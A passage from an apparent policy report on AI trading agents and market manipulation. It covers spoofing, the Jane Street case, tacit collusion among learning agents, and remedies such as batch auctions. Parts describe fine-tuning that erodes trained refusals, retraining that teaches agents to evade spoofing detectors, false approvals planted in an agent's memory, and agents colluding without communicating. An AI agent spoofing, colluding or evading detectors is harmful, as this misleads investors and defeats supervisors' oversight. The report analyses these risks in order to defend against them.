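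Language models can lose constraints less predictably through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, such as records of profitable trades. Those records contain few or no refusals, so the training rarely, if ever, rewards the model for refusing. The AFM warns that narrow fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model starts to behave badly well beyond the task it was trained on. According to the AFM, the effect appears stronger in more capable models, so switching to a newer model may not help.

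Liu and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of this effect, one by Betley and colleagues on narrow fine-tuning and one by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to exploit their rewards. Neither is about trading agents, and how fast such an agent would lose its constraint is uncertain.

In SocioHack, a model trained only on the real regulations later found more loopholes in the planted and invented systems than models trained directly on those systems. Its best version was ahead by more than 15 percentage points, although picking the best of several versions afterwards exaggerates the difference. What the model learned from one set of rules evidently helped it exploit others. An agent that learns to profit from a gap in one exchange's rules might likewise look for gaps elsewhere.

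Retraining an agent on its live results can reinforce spoofing. If the agent spoofs by accident in a few trading sequences and earns unusually large profits from them, the next round of training will favour whatever it did there. Removing only the sequences that raised an alarm leaves in the spoofs that the detector missed, and so may train the agent to evade it. It would be safer to hold back all unusually profitable sequences until someone has checked where the profit came from.

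Another possible defence is to penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version. In SocioHack this hardly affected the number of loopholes found, which isn't surprising, because the model was already good at finding them before training. The penalty can only preserve constraints that the earlier version had. It might work better for a model that reliably refused to spoof before fine-tuning, especially if the new training data also include manipulative requests paired with refusals.

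Controls outside the agent are most valuable against this kind of failure because retraining the agent doesn't change them. Self-match prevention still stops the same wash trades after retraining, and a cap on bids still applies. But other controls still have the gaps they had before.

A filter can also reveal that the constraint inside the agent is weakening. If the filter normally refuses two of the agent's orders a week and refuses 40 in the week after retraining, the firm should go back to the previous version while it investigates. This requires keeping the filter running even when the agent hardly ever triggers it.

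### Operators who remove the constraint

An agent's operator may also remove a constraint on purpose, usually because it reduces profits. Removing most of the constraints in this report takes no special skill.

| Constraint | How the operator can remove it | What the broker might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Switch to another model, or retrain a model it has a copy of | A different model name, if the broker asks for one |
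| Written instruction | Delete it | Nothing |
| Second model as reviewer | Disconnect it | Faster orders, at most |
| Filter in the operator's own software | Switch it off | Orders that the filter used to refuse |
| Broker's own control | Move to another broker | A customer who leaves |

How easily an operator can remove a model's constraints depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it on its own computers, customers can't retrain it freely, and the developer can cut off those who misuse it. An operator that downloads an openly available model can change it however it likes without the developer's knowledge. But even a customer who can't alter a model can switch to a more compliant one, so brokers should assume that some of the agents they serve have no constraints.

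A firm can also remove a constraint gradually, for reasons that seem sensible at the time. Citigroup's staff loosened a control during the pandemic and left it that way. A firm could similarly loosen a spoofing filter that produces too many false alarms in a volatile month, then not restore it. Temporary changes should therefore expire automatically unless someone outside the trading desk renews them.

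The broker's own controls still apply after such changes, so the broker could run the spoofing filter itself. But a trading firm that is a member of the exchange has no broker between it and the order book. If that firm switches off its filter, only the exchange's controls are left, and these do little against spoofing.

### Corrupted data and memory

An outsider may be able to influence an agent without access to its software. In April 2025, an X user with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. According to the AFM, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, went from 4.7% down to 3.4% up within minutes, before the White House denied the rumour. People as well as programs reacted to the post, but it shows how far one unverified message can move prices.

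The order book can be a source of false information too. Wang (2023), in *Combining Agent-Based Simulation and Adversarial Learning to Detect Market Manipulation*, points out that a spoof can mislead a trading algorithm in two ways. It can distort the algorithm's next decision, as in the example of the invented share, where other programs bought because of the false bid. It can also enter the data that future algorithms learn from and may do harm long after the spoofer has cancelled the order. In Wang's simulations, traders that learned from the order book tended to amplify spoofing's effect on prices.

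Language-model agents often store notes from earlier sessions, and a false note can keep influencing their decisions until someone deletes it. The AFM cites academic work in which corrupted memories led crypto-trading agents to make unauthorised transfers. The AFM also says that agents have accepted false claims of authority. An agent that would otherwise refuse a manipulative order might therefore place it if its memory falsely recorded that the compliance department had approved such orders.

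Several defences are available:

- The agent should keep its rules and approvals in a separate store that it can read but not change, and treat everything else in its memory as unverified.
- Each stored note should have a source and an expiry date.
- For a large trade based on news, the agent should need confirmation from a second, independent source. Ten posts that repeat the same rumour count as one source.
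- The firm should save the data behind each order, because otherwise it may be unable to find out later why the agent traded.

Filtering the incoming data helps less. The detector in *Hide-and-Shill* (2025) missed 108 of 1,000 manipulative posts written without the usual keywords. The next-best system missed 311, but even with the better detector, anyone with a language model can cheaply produce thousands of posts, and some are likely to get through. To counter false orders, Wang suggests that a trader can ignore some of the orders in the book when making its estimates. Wang says this makes the trader harder to mislead and keeps it competitive when nobody is spoofing. An exchange could also hide part of its order book, which would reduce the effect of false orders on everyone.

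Pre-trade controls usually don't help against false information. Suppose a fake takeover report leads an agent to buy 300 shares in the supposed target at €10.02. The order is genuine, funded and at the market price, so the broker has no reason to refuse it. The manipulator is whoever spread the report and sold at the higher price, possibly through another broker. A price or position limit would only cap the agent's loss. The AFM suggests that supervisors may need to reinterpret the European ban on market abuse so that it clearly covers people who poison the data that trading systems rely on.

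An outsider may overcome an agent's trained refusal to spoof or to trade with its own account by putting a false approval in its memory. The broker's cap on bids and the exchange's self-match prevention would still apply, because neither depends on the agent's memory.

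## Manipulation and collusion that no single order reveals

The controls described so far check a single order or the sequence of orders from one account. They can miss harm caused by a combination of orders that are each acceptable alone. A manipulator may divide the orders among agents, but learning agents can also settle into a harmful pattern that nobody planned.

### Three lawful orders

Suppose the owner of three agents gives each a different task and broker, and a share trades at €10.00. One agent trades contracts that pay the difference between an agreed price and the share's closing price that day, so the seller gains if the share closes below the agreed price.

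| Agent | Instruction | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Morning buyer | Buy 20,000 shares by noon | €10.06 |
| Contract seller | Sell contracts on 200,000 shares by noon | €10.08 |
| Afternoon seller | Sell 20,000 shares before the close | €10.04 |

The morning purchases push the share price up to about €10.10, which also raises the price of the contracts. The afternoon sales push the share price back to €10.00 by the close. The owner loses €400 on the shares and gains €16,000 on the contracts.

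None of the agents cancels an order or trades with itself, so neither a spoofing detector nor self-match prevention would respond. The instruction to place only orders one would be content to have filled doesn't help either, because the owner wants every order filled. An agent could ask about the owner's other positions, but the owner can lie. The owner may not even have written the three instructions, since a language model planning the day's trading could divide the work this way.

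Someone who could see all three accounts would notice the pattern but couldn't tell from the orders alone whether the accounts were coordinating. Three departments of a large fund might send the same orders on the same day without a common plan.

### The Jane Street case

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of something similar on a far larger scale. The order is attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). The accusation does not depend on the use of AI. Most of the case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares, and options on that index. Call options gain value when the index rises, and put options gain value when it falls. Their final payout depends on the level of the index at the close of their expiry day.

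On such days, far more money rides on the options than on the shares. On 17 January 2024, the day that SEBI examined most closely, options turnover was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares, measured by exposure to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. Someone who moves the shares can therefore influence the price that a much larger group pays for options. SEBI alleges that Jane Street did so in two stages:

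| 17 January 2024 | Shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 09:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 billion rupees | Added 321 billion rupees of bearish exposure |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 billion rupees | Closed some positions and let the rest expire |
| Result for the day | Loss of 0.6 billion rupees | Profit of 7.3 billion rupees |

At the exchange rate Fortune (2025) used for the firm's overall gains in India, the loss was about $7 million and the profit about $87 million. In the first eight minutes, the index rose by about 600 points to 47,177. At that point, a put option that paid out if the index closed below 47,000 cost about 122 rupees. The index closed at 46,064, so the option was worth about 936 rupees.

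SEBI treats four Jane Street companies as one group. An Indian subsidiary handled the buying and selling of shares within a single day, because SEBI does not let foreign portfolio investors do this. A Singapore company earned about 73% of the group's profit from index options over the 27 months SEBI examined. Either company's records alone would have shown only part of the group's trading.

SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days. Over all 15 days, the firm made 39 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options and lost 2 billion on same-day trading in the shares and futures. SEBI also alleges that on three more days the firm engaged in "extended marking the close", trading heavily in shares and futures during the last hour to move the index in favour of its options.

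SEBI started from Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, so its sample can't show how often similar trading lost money. On 17 January, the index opened about 1,550 points lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, and part of the later fall might have happened without the firm's sales.

SEBI's measure of price impact is hard to interpret too. For each trade, SEBI calculated the change in price from the preceding trade, then added up these changes separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. In ICICI Bank, whose shares cost about 990 rupees, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street's morning purchases and −1,659 for everyone else's trades. Much of both totals probably reflects trades alternating between the best bid and the best ask, since the sum counts the same small step thousands of times. The measure shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but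 not what the price would have been without its purchases.

### The arbitrage defence and the state of the case

Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that Jane Street denies manipulation and describes its trading as conventional index arbitrage. An index arbitrageur looks for a gap between the price of the shares and the price implied by the options. If the options are too expensive relative to the shares, it buys the shares and takes a bearish position in the options, earning the difference whichever way the index moves. Jane Street also argues that bank shares sometimes moved against its trades.

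Arbitrage could explain why Jane Street bought shares while selling the index through options, and why it sold the shares in the afternoon, since it would no longer need them once the options expired. The sizes are harder to explain, because the morning's purchases covered only about 14% of the bearish exposure that the firm added. The rest was a bet on a fall. Such a bet is lawful in itself, so the dispute is over whether the firm bought the shares to get a better price on the bet.

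SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets but lifted the ban later in July 2025, after the firm deposited the alleged unlawful gains of about 48.4 billion rupees. Jane Street then went to the Securities Appellate Tribunal to obtain more documents. According to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*, the tribunal paused SEBI's own hearings in September 2025, which delayed any final order. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, and SEBI maintained that it was still investigating (Tiwari, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). The allegations therefore remain unproven.

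### What an agent would have had to know

An agent with the task of buying bank shares on 17 January would have had no reason to refuse if it knew only its own orders. To recognise the alleged scheme, it would have needed to know:

- the options positions of all four companies, and that they were growing
- the group's share of trading in each bank's shares, which was between 15 and 25% for nearly all of them
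- the plan to sell the shares again that afternoon
- whether the firm would have bought the shares without the options

A firm's own systems could supply the first two facts, and the third if someone had recorded the plan. The last is again the question of intent, and people disagreed about the answer even with much more information than an agent would have had. Reviews by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and by SEBI's surveillance department that December found no proof that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*.

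The firm also says it didn't know what the limit was. The exchange warned it in February 2025 against taking large positions, and the firm stopped trading for a few weeks. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reports its counsel's complaint that SEBI never defined "large", although an internal SEBI report referred to a limit of around 5 billion rupees. The position the firm built on the morning of 17 January was 64 times that. An agent could easily have applied such a limit if someone had given it the number.

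A firm can set its own limit without waiting for a regulator to choose one. While its companies' purchases make up a large part of the trading volume in an index's shares, its pre-trade controls could let them add bearish options only up to the value of those purchases. An arbitrageur with matching positions could continue trading, as could a firm that buys shares to reduce the risk of bearish options it already holds, because its options position isn't growing. On 17 January, the control would have allowed 43.7 billion rupees of new bearish exposure and stopped the other 277 billion. It would obstruct options dealers, whose exposure depends partly on what their customers want to trade, so they might need an exception.

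### Collusion without communication

In the Jane Street case, one group controlled all the orders, but tacit collusion doesn't require a common owner. It means keeping prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication.

In a simplified example, two traders know that a share priced at €10.00 is worth €11.20. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

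| Shares each trader buys | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | €10.80 | €1,600 each |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | €10.60 | €1,800 each |
| 4,500 and 3,000 | €10.75 | €2,025 and €1,350 |

If each trader considers only its own profit in the current round, both buy 4,000. They would earn more by buying 3,000 each, but then either could earn €225 more by buying 4,500 instead. These smaller purchases of 3,000 also make the price less informative, because it stops 60 cents below the true value instead of 40.

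Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, test whether learning agents develop such restraint. Their simulated market has a few informed speculators, each run by a separate Q-learning program. Each round has a new asset, and each speculator receives some information about its value and chooses how much to trade. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors ignore news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price, balancing the risk of mispricing the asset against the cost of holding it.

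The programs could not communicate or identify whom they were trading against. They still earned more than they would have by competing, because they responded less strongly to the information they had. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this.

#### Punishing a deviation

In the example, each trader can infer from a final price of €10.75 that the other bought more than 3,000 shares. If both then buy 4,000 for a few rounds, the one that deviated gives up €200 a round. After two rounds, the punishment has cost it more than the €225 it gained.

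The programs reach a similar pattern by trial and error:

1. At first they choose at random, and trading heavily pays well against opponents that often trade lightly.
2. As the random choices become rarer, all of them trade heavily. This moves the price a lot and makes heavy trading less profitable.
3. Occasional experiments show that light trading pays better after rounds in which the price moved only moderately. The programs trade lightly after such rounds, and this produces more of them.
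4. After a large price move, heavy trading still looks best, so all the programs return to it for a while. This works as a punishment, though nobody designed it as one.

This kind of collusion works only if speculators can infer each other's trades from the price. If noise traders can easily move the price by 20 cents, a final price of €10.75 is weak evidence of what the others did. Dou and colleagues therefore observe the collusion only when there is little noise. It also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, speculators trade cautiously to hide what they know even when they aren't colluding, and they can infer too little from the price about each other's trades.

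#### A shared mistake in learning

The other mechanism can work even in a noisy market. Suppose a program buys 4,500 shares in a round when noise traders are also buying. The price jumps, the program earns little, and it lowers its estimate of how profitable heavy trading is. It then avoids heavy trading, so it rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. If luck makes heavy trading look too good, the program keeps choosing it and soon discovers the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the programs become too cautious. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

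Goldstein reports that profits were at collusive levels when noise was low or high, but not in between. In both cases, the market became less liquid and prices less informative.

Refusal offers no protection here, because each order is a genuine purchase of an undervalued asset and is smaller than a competitive trader would send. The agent would have to refuse orders for being too small, but such a rule would make little sense for a single order, since traders have many good reasons to buy less, including limited money and doubts about their information.

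### Agents that plan ahead

The programs in that experiment only react to past results. In later work, described in the same ECB paper, Goldstein and his colleagues gave the programs some ability to anticipate how the market would develop. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, calls such planning the core technology behind agentic AI systems with long-term objectives.

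The planning agents learned to exploit investors who buy because a price is rising. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from €10.00 to €10.50, and the agents together buy 10,000 shares at an average of €10.25. These investors see the price rising and buy, which pushes it to €10.80. The agents sell to them at an average of €10.65, and the price falls back to €10.50. The agents have made €4,000, of which €1,500 comes from selling above the true value.

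In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) describes the result as a bubble followed by a crash-like reversal. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), the research shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. Goldstein says the agents do this without communicating.

This is closer to ordinary manipulation than overly cautious trading is, and surveillance is more likely to detect it because it partly fits the European indicators on quick reversals and short-lived price moves. However, the price settles at a new level that the news justifies, and each agent's share of the buying may be modest. A momentum trader who bought early and sold before the reversal would leave a similar record.

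### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Some critics, such as Brown (2025) in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, reject the word "collusion". Brown argues that it means a secret agreement, and according to the Wharton paper there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it doesn't affect the finding that other investors traded in a less liquid market, at less informative prices.

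It is less clear whether real agents would behave this way, because Q-learning is an old and simple method. The closest evidence on modern learners comes from product pricing. Frick (2026) simulated two competing firms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. The firms' programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. So better learners can collude, but in most of the simulations the high prices were not backed by such punishments.

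The number of rounds also matters. Fifty thousand rounds take about 14 hours of trading at one decision a second, but about 200 years at one a day. Each round in Dou and colleagues' market brings new private information, which few traders receive every second. Real markets may also change before the agents have finished learning.

Real traders are also more varied. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) covers a pricing experiment in which a fast learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. But the review also covers a simulation in which collusion survived with four firms, so collusion is not limited to pairs.

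New competitors could undermine the restraint too. If a third trader in the earlier example also knew the true value and bought 3,000 shares, the price would rise to €10.90. The newcomer would earn €900, and each original trader's profit would fall from €1,800 to €900. But newcomers can compete this way only if they can get the same information, so collusion seems most plausible among a few firms with data that others can't easily buy.

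Variety also depends on who builds the agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that naive traders can produce good market prices only if their mistakes are independent. Independence is doubtful when a few language models serve most retail accounts. The review also describes simulated auctions in which language-model sellers colluded more when they could communicate, though some models were more prone to collude than others.

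Goldstein responds to doubts about realism by arguing that AI agents, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in a laboratory. This is fair for Q-learning programs, though some language models do recognise tests. But it answers only part of the objection. A program can behave the same way in a laboratory and a real market and still get different results, because the real market has different traders.

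Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning and that leading hedge funds increasingly use AI. But Goldstein says there is no available data on which traders rely on which algorithms. So although simulations show that learning traders can collude tacitly, there is not yet any direct evidence of how common this is in live markets.

### Remedies for groups of agents

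Shared surveillance is the most direct way to address misconduct that is split among agents or markets. A supervisor that combines records from several brokers, and from both the share and options markets, could connect the three agents in the first example. It could also search for groups that lose money on shares while making much more on related contracts, as SEBI did. But this happens after the trades, and the Jane Street case suggests that agreeing on what the combined records mean can take years. Only the firm can easily check its combined position before each order, and that check fails if an owner spreads the orders among unconnected firms.

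Identifiers would make the search easier. A code on each order for the person who benefits from it would expose conduct split across several orders. A second code, for the model and version that chose the order, would provide the data Goldstein lacks. Existing rules tend to require less identification. In November 2026, India's National Stock Exchange tightened its rules on fixed internet addresses for private algorithmic traders, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). A fixed address can show which connection an order came from, but not which model chose it or why.

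The codes should be visible to supervisors but not to other traders. Agents that punish deviations from collusion have to infer from the price whether someone deviated. If they could see who sent each order, they could detect deviations far more reliably, which would help them collude.

Tests of several agents together could detect tacit collusion before release. In pricing research that *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) covers, the researchers forced one program to cut its price and watched whether the others retaliated. A tester of trading agents could do the same with quantities:

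1. Run the agents together until their behaviour settles, and compare their profits with those of competing traders in the same simulated market.
2. Force one agent to trade heavily for one round.
3. Check whether the others trade heavily in the next rounds and then return to restraint. If they do, they have probably learned to punish deviations.
4. If they don't, make one agent trade heavily for many rounds. If it earns much more than it had estimated, it was probably too cautious because of a mistake in learning.

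A firm has good reason to correct such a mistake, because its own agent is missing profits, but that reason doesn't apply when the agent profits from mutual restraint. The firm also can't run the full test alone, since it doesn't have its competitors' agents. An exchange or supervisor could host the tests and keep the agents confidential, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever a firm retrained its agent. Even 20 agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the exchange or supervisor could test only a sample.

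Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes that stress tests include a scenario based on the structure of AI-dominated markets. He also calls kill switches partly an illusion and suggests dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback survives. He presents these ideas as speculative preparation for a bad outcome. Segments could limit how far a bubble among planning agents spreads, but they would also leave fewer traders in each market, making collusion easier.

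## Whether refusal removes the incentive for misconduct

Refusal mainly removes an opportunity for misconduct, although in the AFM's hopeful scenario it removes the incentive. Anyone who can place the orders some other way can still make the €40 from the spoof in the invented share. The same passage also includes "market architectures that make manipulation technically challenging", and changes of that kind can reduce the gain itself.

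### When manipulation pays

Over a given period, such as a day, manipulation pays if

*G* − *p* × *F* − *C* > 0

- *G* is the extra profit compared with honest trading, after any losses from unwanted trades.
- *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the manipulator.
- *F* is the penalty.
- *C* is the cost of obtaining an agent that will manipulate.

| Measure | Term it mainly changes |
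|---|---|
| Agents that refuse | *C* rises, because the manipulator needs a different agent |
| Filters at the broker or exchange | *G* falls, because some manipulative orders never reach the book |
| Better surveillance | *p* rises |
| Larger fines and trading bans | *F* rises |
| Changes to how the market works | *G* falls, because false orders mislead fewer people or trade more often |

For illustration, *G* can be taken from Byrd's simulation, where the unconstrained agent earned $39,893 a day more than the reranked one. If *C* is zero and the chance of detection is 1% a day, the penalty has to be $39,893 ÷ 0.01, or about $4 million, to cancel the gain. A manipulator facing that risk is caught after 100 days on average and earns about $4 million extra by then, so the penalty only takes back the average gain.

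The result depends heavily on which spoofer one compares with the reranked agent:

| Spoofer in Byrd's market | Extra profit per day | Penalty needed at 1% a day | Penalty needed at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained agent, bids of 750 shares | $1,773 | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Unconstrained agent, bids of 2,500 shares | $39,893 | $4.0 million | $39.9 million |
| Original hand-written program | $67,114 | $6.7 million | $67.1 million |
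| Unconstrained agent, bids of 1,500 shares | $99,126 | $9.9 million | $99.1 million |

These amounts are only illustrations, because Byrd's fast traders keep losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day without changing their strategy, which real firms would not do.

A penalty may also reduce spoofing without ending it. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) used Nasdaq data to derive a spoofing strategy that weighs the gain against the possible penalty. A manipulator who reasons this way might respond to a larger fine by placing fewer or smaller false orders.

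The hand-written program in the third row of the table uses no machine learning, and on average it earned more than the unconstrained agent did with bids of 2,500 shares. However reliably AI agents refuse, *C* can't rise above the cost of having someone write a program like this, as Coscia did in 2011. Even if the program cost $1 million, the extra $39,893 a day would pay for it in about 25 trading days.

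Refusal matters more for people with less to gain. A private customer who could make €40 from one spoof, and who can't program, may well give up when the agent declines. A firm that never wanted to manipulate also benefits, because the constraint stops its agent from learning to spoof by accident. This prevents harm without changing the firm's motives.

### An honest order book is easier to exploit

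Spoofing works only on traders who take the order book seriously, and they have more reason to do so when fewer of the orders are false. Suppose a trading program buys whenever it sees a large bid. It gains €10 on average if the bid is genuine and loses €30 if it is false. If *s* is the share of large bids that are false, the program's average result is

10 × (1 − *s*) − 30 × *s* = 10 − 40*s*

The program that follows large bids makes money as long as fewer than 25% of them are false. At 30% it would lose money, so its owner would switch it off, and spoofers could no longer profit from it. If refusing agents then cut the share of false bids to 5%, following large bids would earn an average of €8 each time. The owner would switch the program back on, and the remaining spoofers could profit again.

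Those spoofers could also place more false bids until the share of bids that are false was back near 25%, where following the order book is barely profitable. Refusal by some agents therefore lowers that share permanently only if the remaining spoofers can't make up the difference, perhaps because surveillance catches them when they trade more.

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) tested part of this in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, using a simulated market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each trader could ignore the order book or use it to estimate which prices others would accept. The researchers searched for equilibria, in which no trader could do better by switching to another available strategy. They repeated this in nine environments, which differed in how much the share's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it.

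Without a spoofer, at least some traders used the order book in most environments, and this generally made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a false bid for 200 shares just below the best bid. Without that bid, one side of the book held an average of only 12 shares in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The false bid raised prices, and the traders who used the book lost money. When all the ordinary traders could choose their strategies again, fewer of them used the book, but some still did.

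This supports one half of the feedback, that spoofing drives some traders away from the order book. The other half, that the last spoofer earns more in an honest market, is an inference, because the study did not vary the number of spoofers. The effect may also be modest, since an honest market can't add many more traders if many keep using the book even with a spoofer constantly present.

The losses were also modest. Before anyone changed strategy, the traders who used the book lost a total of 184 units in the smaller market, about 1% of the largest possible gains from trade, while those who ignored it gained 19. However, the spoofer in this model reacts instantly, so nobody trades against its false bid. A real spoofer takes some losses, which makes *G* smaller.

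### Spoofing in liquid markets

A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues changed the liquidity of a similar simulated market by adding a market maker and varying how close its orders were to each other and to the share's estimated value. Half of the 24 ordinary traders used the order book. The researchers compared three spoofers in nine versions of the market. One sold at a fixed small margin above the estimated value, one at the best margin the researchers could find for each version, and one at a margin it chose through reinforcement learning.

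Spoofing was far less profitable in the more liquid versions of the market. When the researchers chose the best margin for the spoofer, it asked for 140 ticks (the smallest price steps) above the estimated value in the least liquid market but only 10 in the most liquid. It made many sales at a small profit each in the liquid market, much like an ordinary trader, while in the illiquid market it made fewer sales at a larger profit and did more harm to the traders who used the order book.

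Two effects explain the difference:

- **Other traders' estimates.** A large unfilled bid suggests that buyers have to offer more. Sell orders near the true value suggest that they don't, so the false bid is less persuasive.
- **Competition for the misled buyers.** In the invented share, buyers took 700 shares from other sellers before they reached the spoofer's 1,000. If 7,000 shares had been in front, the false bid would have had to attract ten times as much buying before the spoofer sold anything.

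All three spoofers made a profit in every version, so *G* did not fall to zero. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) derives mathematically when a simplified order book offers no profitable spoof. One of its main quantities is the number of shares the spoofer wants relative to the depth of the book.

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study of identified accounts on the Korea Exchange that found spoofers usually targeted volatile shares of smaller companies. Such shares tend to be less liquid, which fits the simulations. But Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, conclude that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to algorithms learning to manipulate the order book, and the shares they studied are among the most liquid in the world. Both findings can hold if spoofers in large companies' shares make small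 profits on many trades, as in the liquid versions of the simulation.

If refusal made spoofing rarer, more traders would trust the order book, which would increase *G*. Market makers would also have less to fear and might place more orders at better prices, which would reduce *G* and could offset the increase. Gu and colleagues can't determine which effect is stronger, because they fixed both the market maker's behaviour and the number of traders who use the book.

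The simulated market maker also sets its prices from the share's estimated value and mostly ignores other people's orders, so a spoofer can hardly mislead it. Many real market makers watch the order book closely. If a false bid led them to raise their prices, they would stop competing with the spoofer just when it wanted to sell. Liquidity may therefore offer less protection in practice than in the simulation.

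### Who pays for the constraint

A firm that constrains its agent bears the lost profits, false alarms and testing itself, while most of the benefit goes to other traders. This can put the firm at a disadvantage. Suppose two brokers each sell 1,000 of the invented shares for a client. One broker's agent sells honestly and immediately, for an average of €9.99 a share, while the other's spoofs and gets €10.03. A client who compares only these prices will choose the broker whose agent spoofs, probably without knowing why its price is better.

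All firms may still be better off if everyone refuses. Suppose ten similar firms trade with each other, and each one that spoofs gains €40 but costs each of the other nine €5. If all ten spoof, each gains €40 and loses €45, leaving it €5 worse off than if all had refused.

| What the firms do | Result for a firm that spoofs | Result for a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten refuse | | €0 |
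| One spoofs | +€40 | −€5 |
| Nine spoof | €0 | −€45 |
| All ten spoof | −€5 | |

A firm earns €40 more by spoofing, whatever the others do, but if all ten firms spoof, each ends up worse off than if none did. Voluntary constraints are therefore unstable in such a market. A rule that binds every firm would help them all, provided someone enforces it.

In Byrd's market, the ten fast traders had the most reason to demand a constraint. Reranking cut their combined losses by about $6.3 million a day, over 150 times the profit the agent gave up, so they could easily have paid its owner to accept the constraint. But the thousand slower traders earned more when the agent spoofed, as did the traders who ignored the order book in the other two simulations. Support for a constraint may therefore come mainly from firms that use the order book, though a real investor who bought at the inflated price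 would want one too.

The AFM hopes that competition will favour constrained agents instead, as trust in an AI system's behaviour "becomes a meaningful differentiator". This is plausible for brokers with large, long-term clients. A pension fund will sometimes lose money to spoofing, and its reputation would suffer if its own broker's agent spoofed. It could ask for evidence of testing before choosing a broker, and it brings enough business for brokers to care.

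Exchanges also have a motive to favor constrained agents. The AFM warns that large investors may move to private venues if algorithms learn to exploit their orders on public ones. An exchange would lose fees if these investors left, so it could offer constrained agents lower fees or higher message limits. But it also earns fees from very active traders, who may move to other exchanges if it acts alone.

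A reputation for honesty is worth less to a firm that trades only its own money, because it has no clients to attract. Such a firm would need a reward from the exchange, its broker or the supervisor. A broker that serves private customers may want their trust, but few of them could judge whether one agent's constraint is better than another's.

The AFM's most practical proposal is for supervisors to set "more predictable, proportionate expectations" for well-governed AI and to scrutinize opaque systems more closely. Closer scrutiny raises *p* in the formula. If it increased the daily chance of detection from 1% to 4%, the $4 million penalty in the example could fall to $1 million and still cancel the gain.

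A manipulator could obtain the trusted status. If this halved its chance of detection to 0.5%, the penalty needed to deter it would double to $8 million. The reward for good governance should therefore be something like faster approval of new versions, and supervisors should monitor trusted firms' orders as closely as anyone else's.

### Making manipulation less profitable

Unlike refusal, changes to the market itself reduce *G* for every spoofer, including people who trade by hand and programs without AI. They also affect honest traders, so the benefit of each change has to be weighed against any harm to them.

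#### Batch auctions

Most exchanges match orders continuously. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at once. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues (2022), in *The Spoofing Resistance of Frequent Call Markets*, simulated both designs. Their spoofer placed bids for 200 shares just below the best bid and replaced them whenever it saw the best bid change. These are the results with 200 traders and a strongly fluctuating share value:

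| Market | False orders that traded | Spoofer's surplus | Average surplus of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 3 | 6,664 | 6,049 |
| Auction every 10 time steps | 1,457 | −20,796 | 6,739 |
| Auctions at random times, every 10 steps on average | 1,667 | −22,267 | 6,874 |

In the continuous market, the spoofer can withdraw its bids as soon as the orders protecting them are gone. In a market with auctions, the spoofer receives no new prices until the exchange matches the orders, and by then many of its false bids have traded. When traders could choose whether to spoof, spoofing made up 18 to 29% of their strategies in continuous markets with 200 traders and none in markets with auctions.

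However, the spoofer's strategy was designed for continuous trading, and this market works differently. A learning agent might find a better strategy, such as bidding for fewer shares or staying further from the best price. A spoofer could also still do damage if it doesn't care about its losses in this market, perhaps because it holds options on the stock. When the researchers put the spoofer into the auction market in the table, the traders achieved 60% of the possible gains from trade, down from 77%.

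Without spoofing, the auctions did slightly better than continuous trading on this measure, so Liu and colleagues found no general loss of efficiency. In practice, a trader who must buy a share and sell a related contract at the same moment would face extra risk while waiting for an auction. If only one exchange switched to auctions, traders who need speed would probably leave it.

#### Minimum resting times

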